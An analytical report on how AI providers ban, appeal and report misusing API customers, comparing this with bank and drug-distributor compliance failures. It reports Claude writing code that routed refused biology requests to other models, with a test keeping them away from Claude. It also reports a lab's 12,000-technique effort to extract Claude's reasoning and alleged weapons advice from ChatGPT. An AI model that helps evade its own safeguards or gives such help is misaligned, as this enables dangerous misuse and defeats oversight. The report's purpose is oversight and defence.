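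A model provider enforcing its own terms of service is usually free to explain more. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine fintech firm. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic cited policy violations but did not say which terms the firm had broken. Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained that the only way to appeal was a Google form. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, many other users said they had been filling in that form for months without success.

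Belo's suspension turned out to be a false positive, and the firm got its accounts back. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classified the case as an AI incident because the mistake had disrupted the firm's work. Molina's complaint went viral among developers, which gave Belo an advantage that most customers lack.

### Appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans and appeals. The table combines its counts for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half (Anthropic, 2026) with its latest figures.

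| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned faster, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. The figures cover all accounts, so they don't show how often Anthropic wrongly banned an API customer.

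They also leave the true error rate very uncertain. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number was about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably much too high, because honest people have more reason to appeal than someone who opened 500 fake accounts. But some honest people give up, and reviewers may reject valid appeals. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people recheck a random sample of unappealed bans.

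OpenAI distinguishes between warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and lets customers contest all three. It tells them to look for the reason in the notice they received, but some customers say these notices are too vague to be useful. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that a warning did not identify the prompt or the rule involved. Another wrote in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* that OpenAI had deactivated their account in June 2026 for testing the security of their own app, and had then rejected an appeal. Nobody has confirmed this claim, and an attacker would also claim to be testing their own app.

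A provider has some reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would help criminals avoid the detector. It can still give the category of misuse, the dates and the affected API key. These details would help an honest company search its own logs for the cause, and they would reveal little about the detector.

The review also has to be quick. OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need their cyber access back before a seven-day restriction ends, so a review only helps them if it finishes before then. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users that responses are taking longer than normal. A provider that cannot review an appeal within a day or two should restore the low-risk parts of the service in the meantime, unless it has strong evidence of serious harm. The reviewer should be someone other than the person who closed the account.

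### Where banned users go

A correct ban may not stop the misuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that served virologists working on chikungunya, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began sending biology requests that Claude would refuse to other, more permissive models. Before each release, a test checked that these requests did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

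Other banned or blocked users also switched to different accounts or models. Alibaba's traffic shifted to a second pool of accounts, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, and the bird flu researcher used Anthropic's weakest models.

Some customers no longer needed the provider by the time it banned them. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The ban ended his design work, but the finished system ran on local models and was unaffected. When Anthropic banned members of a weapons group in Yemen, they had already built simulation software that worked offline.

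Displacement reduces the benefit of a ban. If half of all misusers return immediately, closing an account prevents about half as much harm, and in the example with the $200,000 cost, the provider would need to be 89% sure of misuse instead of 80%. But displacement can still hinder the misuser. The bird flu researcher, for example, got much less help from the weak models than a strong one could have given.

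This suggests that a provider should also protect its older models against the most dangerous uses, at least those capable enough to help. Before closing an account, it should also look for others controlled by the same people. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was designing an armed drone swarm. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, but leaving them open would have given the team an easy way back.

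### Watching before closing

Finding those other accounts takes time, so a provider may want to leave a suspect account open and watch it. An immediate closure warns the owner, who can change payment cards and networks before the provider finds the rest. Attackers can also learn from refusals. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

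The case for watching an account is weak while someone is being harmed. In one of the intrusions by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that recognises such an attack should stop it at once and warn the victim, even if it never finds the attacker's other accounts. It should also close an account quickly when the next reply could contain dangerous information that the provider can't reliably block.

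Leaving an account open to watch it makes more sense for illicit distillation, because a few thousand more answers add little to the millions a lab may already have. The decision is harder for the dating-app fraud, where another day of watching might have revealed more of the studio's accounts, but thousands of people would have spent that day paying to talk to invented people.

A provider that leaves an account open to watch it can limit the damage by blocking the most harmful requests, capping the account's volume and setting a date for a decision. Someone outside the investigation should approve any extension, because investigators can nearly always learn a little more by waiting.

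## Reporting customers to authorities and to other providers

A provider that closes an account can also report what it found to the police, the victims, or another provider the customer may try next. Drug distributors and banks have sent the US government millions of reports on their customers, far more than anyone could read closely. Investigators got much more use out of the banks' reports, partly because they could search them.

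### Suspicious order reports that nobody could find

According to the Federal Register, suspicious order reports exist to give DEA investigators early information about possible crimes. Most distributors sent their reports to the nearest DEA field office, as the regulation required. The DEA had built a central database in 2008 but had no way to add the reports that field offices received. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had broken DEA rules and signed agreements to report to headquarters.

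When the inspector general's staff asked several field offices for the missing reports, employees there could not find them and did not know they were supposed to keep them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke". Field staff had no access to it until 2017.

GAO counted at least 1.5 million electronic suspicious order reports since 2014. The true total is higher, because the DEA could not count the reports in its field offices, some of which were on paper. GAO interviewed eight of the DEA's 23 field divisions. Two said that a report had been the main reason for opening a criminal investigation in the past year, once in one division and one to three times in the other. A third recalled two convictions in cases that began with a report. The eight divisions don't necessarily represent the rest, and the DEA did not track how many cases began this way, but these are very few cases for 1.5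 million reports.

DEA officials blamed the contents of the reports. The regulation did not require distributors to say why an order was suspicious, and many reported every order above a fixed threshold without explanation. One field division found reports based only on thresholds useless, but it described a particular company's reports as "spot on" and said they always deserved a follow-up. That company had visited the customer itself and described the evidence in detail.

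The DEA did use the reports to police the companies that sent them. Six of the eight divisions consulted the reports during routine inspections, and DOJ OIG noted that most major enforcement actions against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on these reports or their absence. This pressures distributors to report, but it also gives them a reason to write for the inspector who will check whether they filed, instead of for the more important reader, an investigator looking for a bad pharmacy.

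The SUPPORT Act of 2018 required the DEA to set up a central database for all distributors, which opened in October 2019. Its form requires distributors to choose a reason for each report: large size, unusual frequency, unusual pattern or "other". They may add an explanation of up to 200 characters. Using the database was voluntary at first. The DEA's 2020 proposal, which is still not final, would make it compulsory and prescribe what each report must contain. DOJ's *Department of Justice; Withdrawal of Rulemaking Actions* (2025) withdrew 16 other published rulemakings but not this one.

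The DEA's own analysis has improved more. In 2021 the agency introduced a platform for spotting unusual drug sales and a portal that automatically sends leads to field staff. GAO at first objected that the DEA was measuring its output rather than the results, but has since marked all four of GAO's 2020 recommendations as implemented.

### Why investigators use banks' reports

Financial firms filed 4.1 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, about 11,000 a day. All of them went to one FinCEN database, where an investigator can search for a name, address or phone number. A report that looked unimportant when the bank filed it may become useful two years later, when the same name comes up in a fraud case.

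Official evidence that law enforcement uses bank reports is fairly strong. FinCEN found that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of SARs. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that 72% of their personnel had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These figures include people who looked at a report and learned little, and they can't be used to estimate how many cases would have failed without one. Still, they suggest that investigators have a working archive of bank reports, while the DEA had no comparable archive.

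A model provider needs a fast route for reporting a customer who may be about to hurt someone, and a separate route for evidence that can wait. Banks have a similar arrangement. A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after detecting the activity, but must also telephone law enforcement if the matter is urgent.

### What protects a bank that reports

The law protects a bank from customers' lawsuits over both the reports it requires and those the bank makes voluntarily. Courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith, but a bank that makes an honest mistake is protected either way.

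US model providers have comparable protection in only a few areas, such as reports of child sexual abuse material. Federal privacy law also lets a communications provider give a user's messages to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but it is unsettled how far that law applies to conversations with an AI model. A provider that reports a customer for suspected fraud has less protection. Its terms of service may permit the disclosure, but it could still have to defend a lawsuit if its suspicion was wrong.

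The ban on telling the customer about a SAR also applies to the bank's employees and the officials who receive the report. It keeps suspects from moving their money and protects the staff who wrote the report from retaliation. Model providers are under no such general ban, though a court can order a provider to keep a particular demand for records secret. They can therefore wait to tell a customer until an investigation no longer needs secrecy, which seems better than copying the banks' permanent silence.

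Banks may also voluntarily share information with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank registers with FinCEN, checks that the other bank has registered, and can then exchange information about customers it suspects of money laundering or terrorist financing, with protection from lawsuits. It may not share a SAR or reveal that one exists. If someone splits $45,000 in cash among five banks, the banks can use section 314(b) to connect the deposits, but one of them first has to suspect something and guess which others to ask.

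Model providers have no equivalent legal protection for sharing information about customers in general. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers part of the problem by protecting companies that exchange technical details of attacks. But it was not meant to cover dating-app fraud or dangerous biology, and Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for six weeks in 2025.

### What AI companies share now

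Published threat reports are the most visible form of sharing. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It does not say how often the company did this or what the recipients did with the intelligence. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report helps other companies know what to look for but is a poor guide to typical misuse.

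Published reports can help people who see a different part of the same crime. One of Anthropic's cases involved a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malicious software to guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July. Anthropic could see the group using Claude to build and run its tools, activity that Microsoft would not normally see.

The case also shows how quickly some shared information goes out of date. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and kept rebuilding it until they didn't. A list of known malicious files would therefore soon have been useless. Information about how the group sets up accounts or which networks it uses should last longer, because those are harder to change automatically.

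A public report months later comes too late for victims. In another case, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours. Those organisations needed to know that day to cancel the tokens.

AI companies also share information privately. After the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. These are details, such as network addresses and prompt templates, that another company can search for in its own logs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have had an agreement since 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

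A bare warning that a customer is suspicious would be much less useful than these details. When GAO asked drug distributors about seeing each other's suspicious orders, one said this would not help because it could not tell how the other company had decided an order was suspicious. Another said distributors might be running "wildly different" systems. AI labs' classifiers differ from one another at least as much.

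Sharing names is also riskier. Belo, an Argentine firm that Anthropic wrongly suspended, could have lost access to every major model if other providers had copied the ban. A provider that receives a warning should check its own records before acting, and a provider that overturns a ban should tell everyone it warned. For customers who only split their traffic between providers, the providers could compare combined totals without sharing names, as the planned drug clearinghouse would.

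### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in an attack on Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Software had flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered banning it and referring it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so they only banned it. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed.

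Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in how the story is told. OpenAI's letter does not mention a disagreement. If the newspaper is right, the detection worked, and the failure was in the rule for what to do next or in how the leaders applied it.

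Under that rule, OpenAI referred a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI said that under the new criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

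The letter says that this work began "several months ago", which was before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by February, rechecking old bans might have found the account in time. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review earlier cases under the new standard and report any that met it to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. Leaving out this commitment would be odd, because the accounts most worth rechecking are those that reviewers nearly referred the first time.

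OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses for violence. The Canadian government had threatened to legislate if the company made no changes, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in October that the company was contesting the order. The province also sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented what happened there.

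Calling the police in June might have made a difference, but nobody can be sure. The police would have had to take the warning seriously, find lawful grounds to act and keep paying attention for eight months. The contents of the chats also matter and are still disputed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a November media report alleging that ChatGPT had given the attacker advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If some of those chats took place after the ban, missing the second account was at least as serious a failure as not calling the police.

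### What is different about an API customer

The attacker was a ChatGPT user, so OpenAI dealt directly with the person who wrote the messages. If the same messages had come through another company's companion app, OpenAI might have known only the company's name and, at best, a random number identifying the user. The app's maker would have had the user's email address or payment card details. Before calling the police, a provider would have to reach someone at that company, possibly in the middle of the night.

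Providers can use their contracts to prepare for emergencies. An API customer whose product lets the public chat freely should name an emergency contact who can identify a user at any hour, and promise to keep the necessary records. If the company doesn't answer, the provider can still give the police the company's name and the user's ID number, and the police can demand the rest from the company. Under zero data retention, the provider may have no conversation to hand over unless it saves flagged exchanges in emergencies.

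The provider also has to decide whether the company itself is a suspect. Asking a marketing firm about one subscriber makes sense, but asking the dating-app studio about its personas would only have warned the people running the fraud.

OpenAI's old threshold, an imminent risk of physical harm, would be a bad fit for most API misuse. A provider that used it for everything would never report a fraud that reaches 25,000 people or the theft of a million payment cards. Providers need separate criteria for fraud, computer intrusion and biological work, with different deadlines and recipients.

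### How suspicious is suspicious enough

A low bar for reporting catches more real cases, but it can make them harder to find among the reports. In an invented example, reviewers at a provider pass 2,000 worrying cases a year to a manager who decides which to report. The evidence is strong in 50 cases, of which 80% are real; moderate in 450, of which 20% are real; and weak in 1,500, of which 2% are real. The police can investigate 300 cases a year.

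| Cases the provider reports | Reports | Innocent customers reported | Real cases police reach, picking at random | Real cases police reach, taking the strongest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Strong and moderate | 500 | 370 | 78 | 90 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,840 | 24 | 90 |

With the high bar, the provider doesn't report 120 of the 160 real cases. With the lowest bar, it reports all 160, but the police reach only 24 of them if they can't tell the reports apart, which is the danger Takáts's model describes. Ranking the reports solves that problem and lets the police reach 90, but the provider has still reported 1,470 extra innocent customers for no gain that year.

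Being reported can have serious consequences even if the police take no action, because the customer's name may stay in a database for years and affect how officials treat them later. People who write crime novels, test security systems or confide violent thoughts to a chatbot instead of acting on them may stop if they expect the provider to tell the police. Some API customers would switch to running open-weight models themselves, where no provider can see what they do.

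The authorities are not always trustworthy. Providers have customers in countries where criticising the government is a crime, and a provider that reported whatever looked illegal under local law would be informing on dissidents. Providers should base referrals on the harm they are trying to prevent, and decide in advance which governments they will report to.

Providers should require the least evidence for a report when the possible harm is severe and imminent. If experienced reviewers think there is a one in ten chance that a user will try to kill someone, the provider should call the police, even though nine in ten such calls will be about people who would not have done so. A one in ten chance that a customer is reselling access does not justify a report to anyone. Fraud falls between the two, and the provider can usually take a few days to check it properly, as the drug company with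 the "spot on" reports did.

### What to put in a report

The reports that DEA investigators valued gave reasons and evidence. A report on an API customer also has to separate the account holder from the person who sent the requests, because a thief with a stolen key leaves the victim's name on everything. A useful form might have these fields:

| Field | What the provider should write |
|---|---|
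| Urgency | What could happen, to whom, and how soon |
| Account holder | Name, country and contact details, and which of these the provider has verified |
| Suspected user | The account holder, an end user, a reseller's customer or a thief, with the reasons for thinking so |
| What happened | A short account with dates, and the few requests and replies that matter most |
| Help given | Which replies the model delivered and which the provider blocked |
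| Other explanations | What an innocent customer might have been doing, and how the reviewer checked |
| Confidence | How likely the reviewer thinks misuse is, so that readers can rank the report |
| Victims | Known targets, and whether anyone has warned them |
| Related accounts | Other accounts under the same control, and what connects them |
| Action taken | Whether the account is open, restricted or closed, and what the customer knows |
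| Records | What the provider still holds, when it will delete it, and whom to contact |

The provider should not attach the customer's whole history to its report, because most of it will be irrelevant and some will belong to innocent end users. If investigators need more, they can ask for it through the courts while the provider preserves the records.

The field for other explanations protects honest customers best, but it is also the one a busy reviewer will be most tempted to skip. A reviewer who has to write down why a security firm might send these requests may notice that the customer is a security firm. The provider should also number each report, so that it can send a correction if an appeal succeeds, and ask the recipient later whether the report was useful. If it doesn't ask, it could send thousands of reports a year, as the drug distributors did, without learning that nobody was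 using them.

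## Keeping monitoring independent of sales

Model providers find it hard to close a customer's account or report the customer partly because they earn money from that customer. Suppose a provider earns $2 million a year from one company and pays the salesperson 5% of that. If a reviewer closes the account, the salesperson loses $100,000 a year and the reviewer gains nothing. If the reviewer leaves it open, people outside the provider bear most of any harm from misuse.

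The conflict between sales and monitoring is weaker for some kinds of misuse. A lab that copies a model may become a competitor, so the provider has its own reason to stop the lab, even if the lab pays for every exchange. But the dating-app studio cost its provider nothing, and a sales team would have seen only a customer whose traffic was growing.

### TD Bank's flat budget

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to file accurate reports of large cash transactions, and to fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. Its monitoring software used about 40 rules, which banks call scenarios. According to the Justice Department's charges (2024), TD added no scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine.

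FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a dozen scenarios that TD introduced between 2013 and 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the start of that period. The two agencies agree about the later years. FinCEN found that staff proposed six new scenarios between 2017 and 2021, none of which the bank introduced in that time.

Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software also left 92% of the bank's transactions by number, and 74% by value, unchecked. These transactions were worth $18.3 trillion and included domestic electronic transfers, most cheques, and transfers between accounts at TD. TD had never systematically reviewed whether it was safe to leave them out, though many were low-risk, such as electronic transfers for wages and household bills. In 2012, staff proposed monitoring domestic transfers, and an executive refused. Another employee tried in 2019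 and again in 2020, without success.

Some of TD's monitoring could hardly ever produce an alert. In 2020 the bank added personal payments through Zelle, a money transfer service, to two existing monitoring scenarios, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 in any 30 days. Executives nevertheless told the bank's regulator in 2021 that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

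The main cause was pressure to limit spending. TD expected each department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". The two executives in charge of preventing money laundering praised themselves in their annual self-assessments for keeping to it. TD spent less on its US programme in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%. According to FinCEN, managers described developing new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless it was absolutely required. When staff reviewed the scenarios for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives.

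This could happen without anyone in sales overruling an investigator. Better monitoring would have produced more alerts, and TD would have had to hire people to read them.

TD's executives had also seen that this could lead to charges. After prosecutors charged U.S. Bank's parent company in 2018, one of the executives assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, tested for missed cases below its thresholds. In fact, TD had almost stopped this testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the threshold of only one scenario.

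Revenue did influence how TD treated individual customers. In 2021 the bank took on a group of New York companies that claimed to deal in precious metals and soon began depositing large amounts of cash. According to FinCEN, the sales team thought the cash made the relationship "so lucrative". The team was also nervous about the cash, but the bank waived fees for the group as a gesture of good faith. A monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses would have raised more than 150 alerts about these customers, but TD had paused it in 2011, supposedly for a short time, and kept it off while they were making the deposits.

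TD was also slow to close accounts. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year, and the average closure took nearly four months. Between 2018 and 2021, customers TD had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts.

The Justice Department's share of the penalty was about $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists smaller penalties from two other regulators. After the agencies credited some payments against others, the total was about $3.1 billion, more than the US bank's $2.3 billion profit for 2023. American Banker's *How a TD Bank teller laundered millions for $50 bribes* (2026) reports that TD expected to spend $1 billion on repairs through 2026.

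TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. Even a penalty this large may have a limited effect on managers, because it came years after they had taken credit for keeping costs down.

### Morris & Dickson's default was to ship

Morris & Dickson, a drug wholesaler in Louisiana, relied partly on its salespeople to notice suspicious customers. It also relied on delivery drivers, the employees who filled orders, its own software and outside reports on each pharmacy. According to DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the company sent the agency three suspicious order reports from January 2014 to the spring of 2018. A DEA statistician found about 12,200 unusually large orders of oxycodone and hydrocodone in the same period.

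The company disputed that count. Its expert objected, among other things, that the statistician had compared each order with later orders as well as earlier ones. When the statistician compared each order only with earlier ones, he still found about 12,000, although the company argued that many of them were different orders. The DEA called its figure a ballpark estimate and did not claim that all of these orders were suspicious.

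The company's next actions are better evidence. In May 2018 the DEA tried to suspend its registrations, and the company brought in consultants to build a new system. It then reported about 3,915 suspicious orders in 11 weeks.

The old software, which the company had used since 2017, flagged an order only if it was more than ten times the pharmacy's average for that drug over the previous 90 days. It sent an email or text message to one compliance officer, and the order shipped unless that officer stopped it, so flagged orders went out when the officer was ill or busy. The new system holds a flagged order until the compliance team has reviewed it.

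The outside reports should have prompted Morris & Dickson to ask questions even without good software. At one customer, the Wellness Pharmacy, 64% to 69% of prescriptions were for controlled drugs. A DEA expert testified that anything above 15% was a warning sign. The company kept supplying the pharmacy and reported none of its orders. An employee wrote of another customer, "Too much cash, too much growth", and noted that a colleague would give the pharmacy a warning, but the company did not report that customer either.

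Morris & Dickson gave up some sales by cutting off controlled drugs to 42 pharmacies between 2014 and 2016. But it sent the DEA only one report in that time, so investigators mostly did not learn which pharmacies it had dropped or why. When it asked another customer, Hephzibah Pharmacy, to deal with the problems in its report, the pharmacy decided to change wholesalers. A company that enforces its rules can lose business this way to a less careful competitor, and the authorities need to know when this happens.

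After the decision, Morris & Dickson (2023) said that the DEA's field office had told the company that the office was not acting on such reports. This is plausible, since other field offices lost so many reports. The office's inaction may explain why the company saw little point in reporting the orders, but it doesn't explain why the company shipped them.

The company paid a $22 million civil penalty in May 2019, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved*. That August, a DEA judge recommended revoking both of its registrations. PBS's *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked* (2023) reports that the company kept shipping drugs for nearly four years before the DEA revoked the registrations.

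An appeals court then put the revocation on hold, and the DEA (2024) settled the case the following February. Morris & Dickson admitted wrongdoing, gave up one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of stricter reporting, but it never had to stop distributing controlled drugs altogether.

### Separating the two jobs

The 2022 opioid settlement with AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson has rules meant to keep sales staff out of monitoring. Employees who monitor controlled drugs may not report to the sales department, and salespeople may not decide whom the monitoring team hires or what it pays them. The companies may tie the team's pay to total sales, but not to targets for selling controlled drugs. For five years, an outside monitor reviews samples of the team's work, including requests to raise thresholds.

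These rules are a sensible response to the allegation that McKesson's staff in Colorado raised limits so that customers' orders would go through. There seems to be no public evidence yet of how well they work.

Separating monitoring from sales would have done little for TD Bank. The officer responsible for its US anti-money-laundering programme reported to the bank's chief risk officer and to the global head of anti-money-laundering, not to sales. That officer and the global head still kept spending on monitoring low because the bank judged them on costs.

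A model provider has to protect the monitoring team's budget as well as its independence. It could make the budget grow with traffic, so that the team gets more money for review when requests double, unless it can show that it doesn't need it. The provider should not give the head of monitoring a bonus for lower costs or fewer alerts, at least until someone independent has checked that the team isn't missing more misuse. A small startup may have to rely more on an outsider, because the same founder often signs the big contracts and decides which customers to ban.

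The outsider also needs to be independent. Morris & Dickson hired Louis Milione, who had run the DEA's diversion office, as part of a $3 million contract, according to the Associated Press (2023). Milione testified for the company that it had "spared no expense" on its new system. By the time of the decision he had returned to the DEA as its principal deputy administrator, though the agency says he had no contact with the people deciding the case. Because the company chose him and paid him, other people had a reason to doubt his testimony, even though it may well have been accurate.

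FinCEN was more careful about TD's monitor. The bank must propose at least three candidates, and FinCEN chooses among them. Candidates must not have worked for TD or represented it in the previous two years. TD pays the monitor but may not hire that person, or discuss doing so, until two years after the job ends. A separate consultant must review transactions since 2018 that raised no alert because of gaps in the software, and report by April 2027.

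A model provider could copy most of this without a court case. It has no regulator to choose the assessor, but several large customers or an industry body could choose one from the provider's list. The provider should also agree in advance that the assessor may publish the results, except for details that would help attackers.

### What an assessor could test

An assessor of TD's programme would have learned more by looking for decisions that money might have influenced than by reading only the policies, which made the programme look adequate.

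The assessor should ask for every case in which the safety team recommended closing an account and someone else refused or delayed it, along with what each customer paid. Suppose the team recommends 200 closures in a year, 20 of them for large customers. Managers overrule 9 of the 180 recommendations about small customers (5%) and 6 of the 20 about large ones (30%). If size made no difference, at least 6 of the 15 overruled recommendations would involve large customers in only about one year in 760.

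Large customers might still deserve more reversals, since their compliance staff can answer questions quickly. The assessor therefore has to read the six files to see whether they contain new evidence or just a message from the account manager. The assessor should also compare how long closures take, because delaying a ban by four months helps a misuser nearly as much as not imposing one.

**Changes to thresholds.** The assessor can compare the provider's record of threshold changes with the sales team's emails and meeting notes, and count how many increases came within a week of a request from sales. The record should include rules that the provider switched off, or the assessor would miss changes like TD's. If nearly every change over two years reduced the number of alerts, the assessor should ask what evidence supported each one. Better software may be the reason, in which case the provider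 should be able to show that it still catches known misusers.

A random sample of accounts without alerts can reveal missed misuse, but only if the assessor draws it from a list that includes unmonitored traffic. A sample drawn from the transactions in TD's monitoring software would have left out 92% of the bank's transactions. The assessor should start from billing records, which cover everyone who pays, and compare the number of requests billed with the number the provider's classifiers scored. If the provider billed for 10 billion requests and scored 7 billion, the assessor should find out why the other 3 billion were not scored. They might come from an older model, a new product that nobody connected to the classifier, or a large customer with a special exemption.

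This comparison doesn't require anyone to read a customer's text, so it also works under zero data retention. It can't cover sales through a cloud platform unless the platform shares its counts.

The assessor can also make test purchases while posing as a misuser, as Findley and colleagues posed as customers for shell companies. It might open 20 accounts for invented businesses, half with small budgets and half with large ones, and send similar suspicious requests from each. The requests should be safe even if the model answers them. For example, the assessor could ask for help breaking into a server that it owns, or for fake notices from a bank that doesn't exist. If the provider closes the small accounts within three days but sends the large ones a friendly email from sales, it is hard to explain the difference by anything except the customers' budgets.

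A few of the provider's senior people have to approve the test because it breaks the terms of service, but the reviewers and the sales team must not know which accounts are fake. The test takes up some of the reviewers' time. Even if the provider catches all 20 accounts, it could still be missing up to about 14% of similar misusers, and real criminals may be more patient than an assessor with a deadline. A failure is more informative. For example, a test customer at TD could have sent $8,000 through Zelle within five days, most of the monthly limit, without triggering either of the two scenarios.

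By late 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared to have published results from tests like these. The closest is Anthropic's half-yearly count of bans and successful appeals. Anthropic could make the count much more useful by breaking it down by how much each customer paid and adding the bans that its own managers refused or reversed.

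## What the law asks of model providers and what it could add

Model providers do most of their customer checks and monitoring voluntarily. As of early December 2026, no US federal law appears to require them to verify API customers in general or to monitor what those customers do. Several laws and orders still affect these checks, and some can penalise a provider for not knowing something that only a customer check would have revealed.

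| Rule | Status | Must a provider know its API customers? | Must it monitor them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | In force | Not expressly, but serving a banned customer by mistake can bring a penalty | No |
| US chip-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | No, but chip sellers and data centres need to know who owns large users | No |
| US cloud proposal of January 2024 | Not final | Only if its service counts as cloud infrastructure | Mostly no |
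| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | No, though the government helps choose the first customers | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | No, but the code lists vetted access as one safeguard | It must track serious risks from its largest models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No, but a large developer must follow its own published safety plan |
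| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No | No, with similar duties to California's |

### Safety laws for the largest developers

The California and New York laws address catastrophic risks. California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report the most serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for its incident reports.

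Neither law would have required anyone to find the dating-app studio, whose fraud was far too small. But a California developer must follow its own plan. If it promises there to vet customers before giving them dangerous biological capabilities, skipping the check could break the law. Because this makes a voluntary promise enforceable, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise less.

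The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering requests and outputs and limiting API access to vetted users. A provider may choose other safeguards if they are equally effective.

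### Sanctions and export rules

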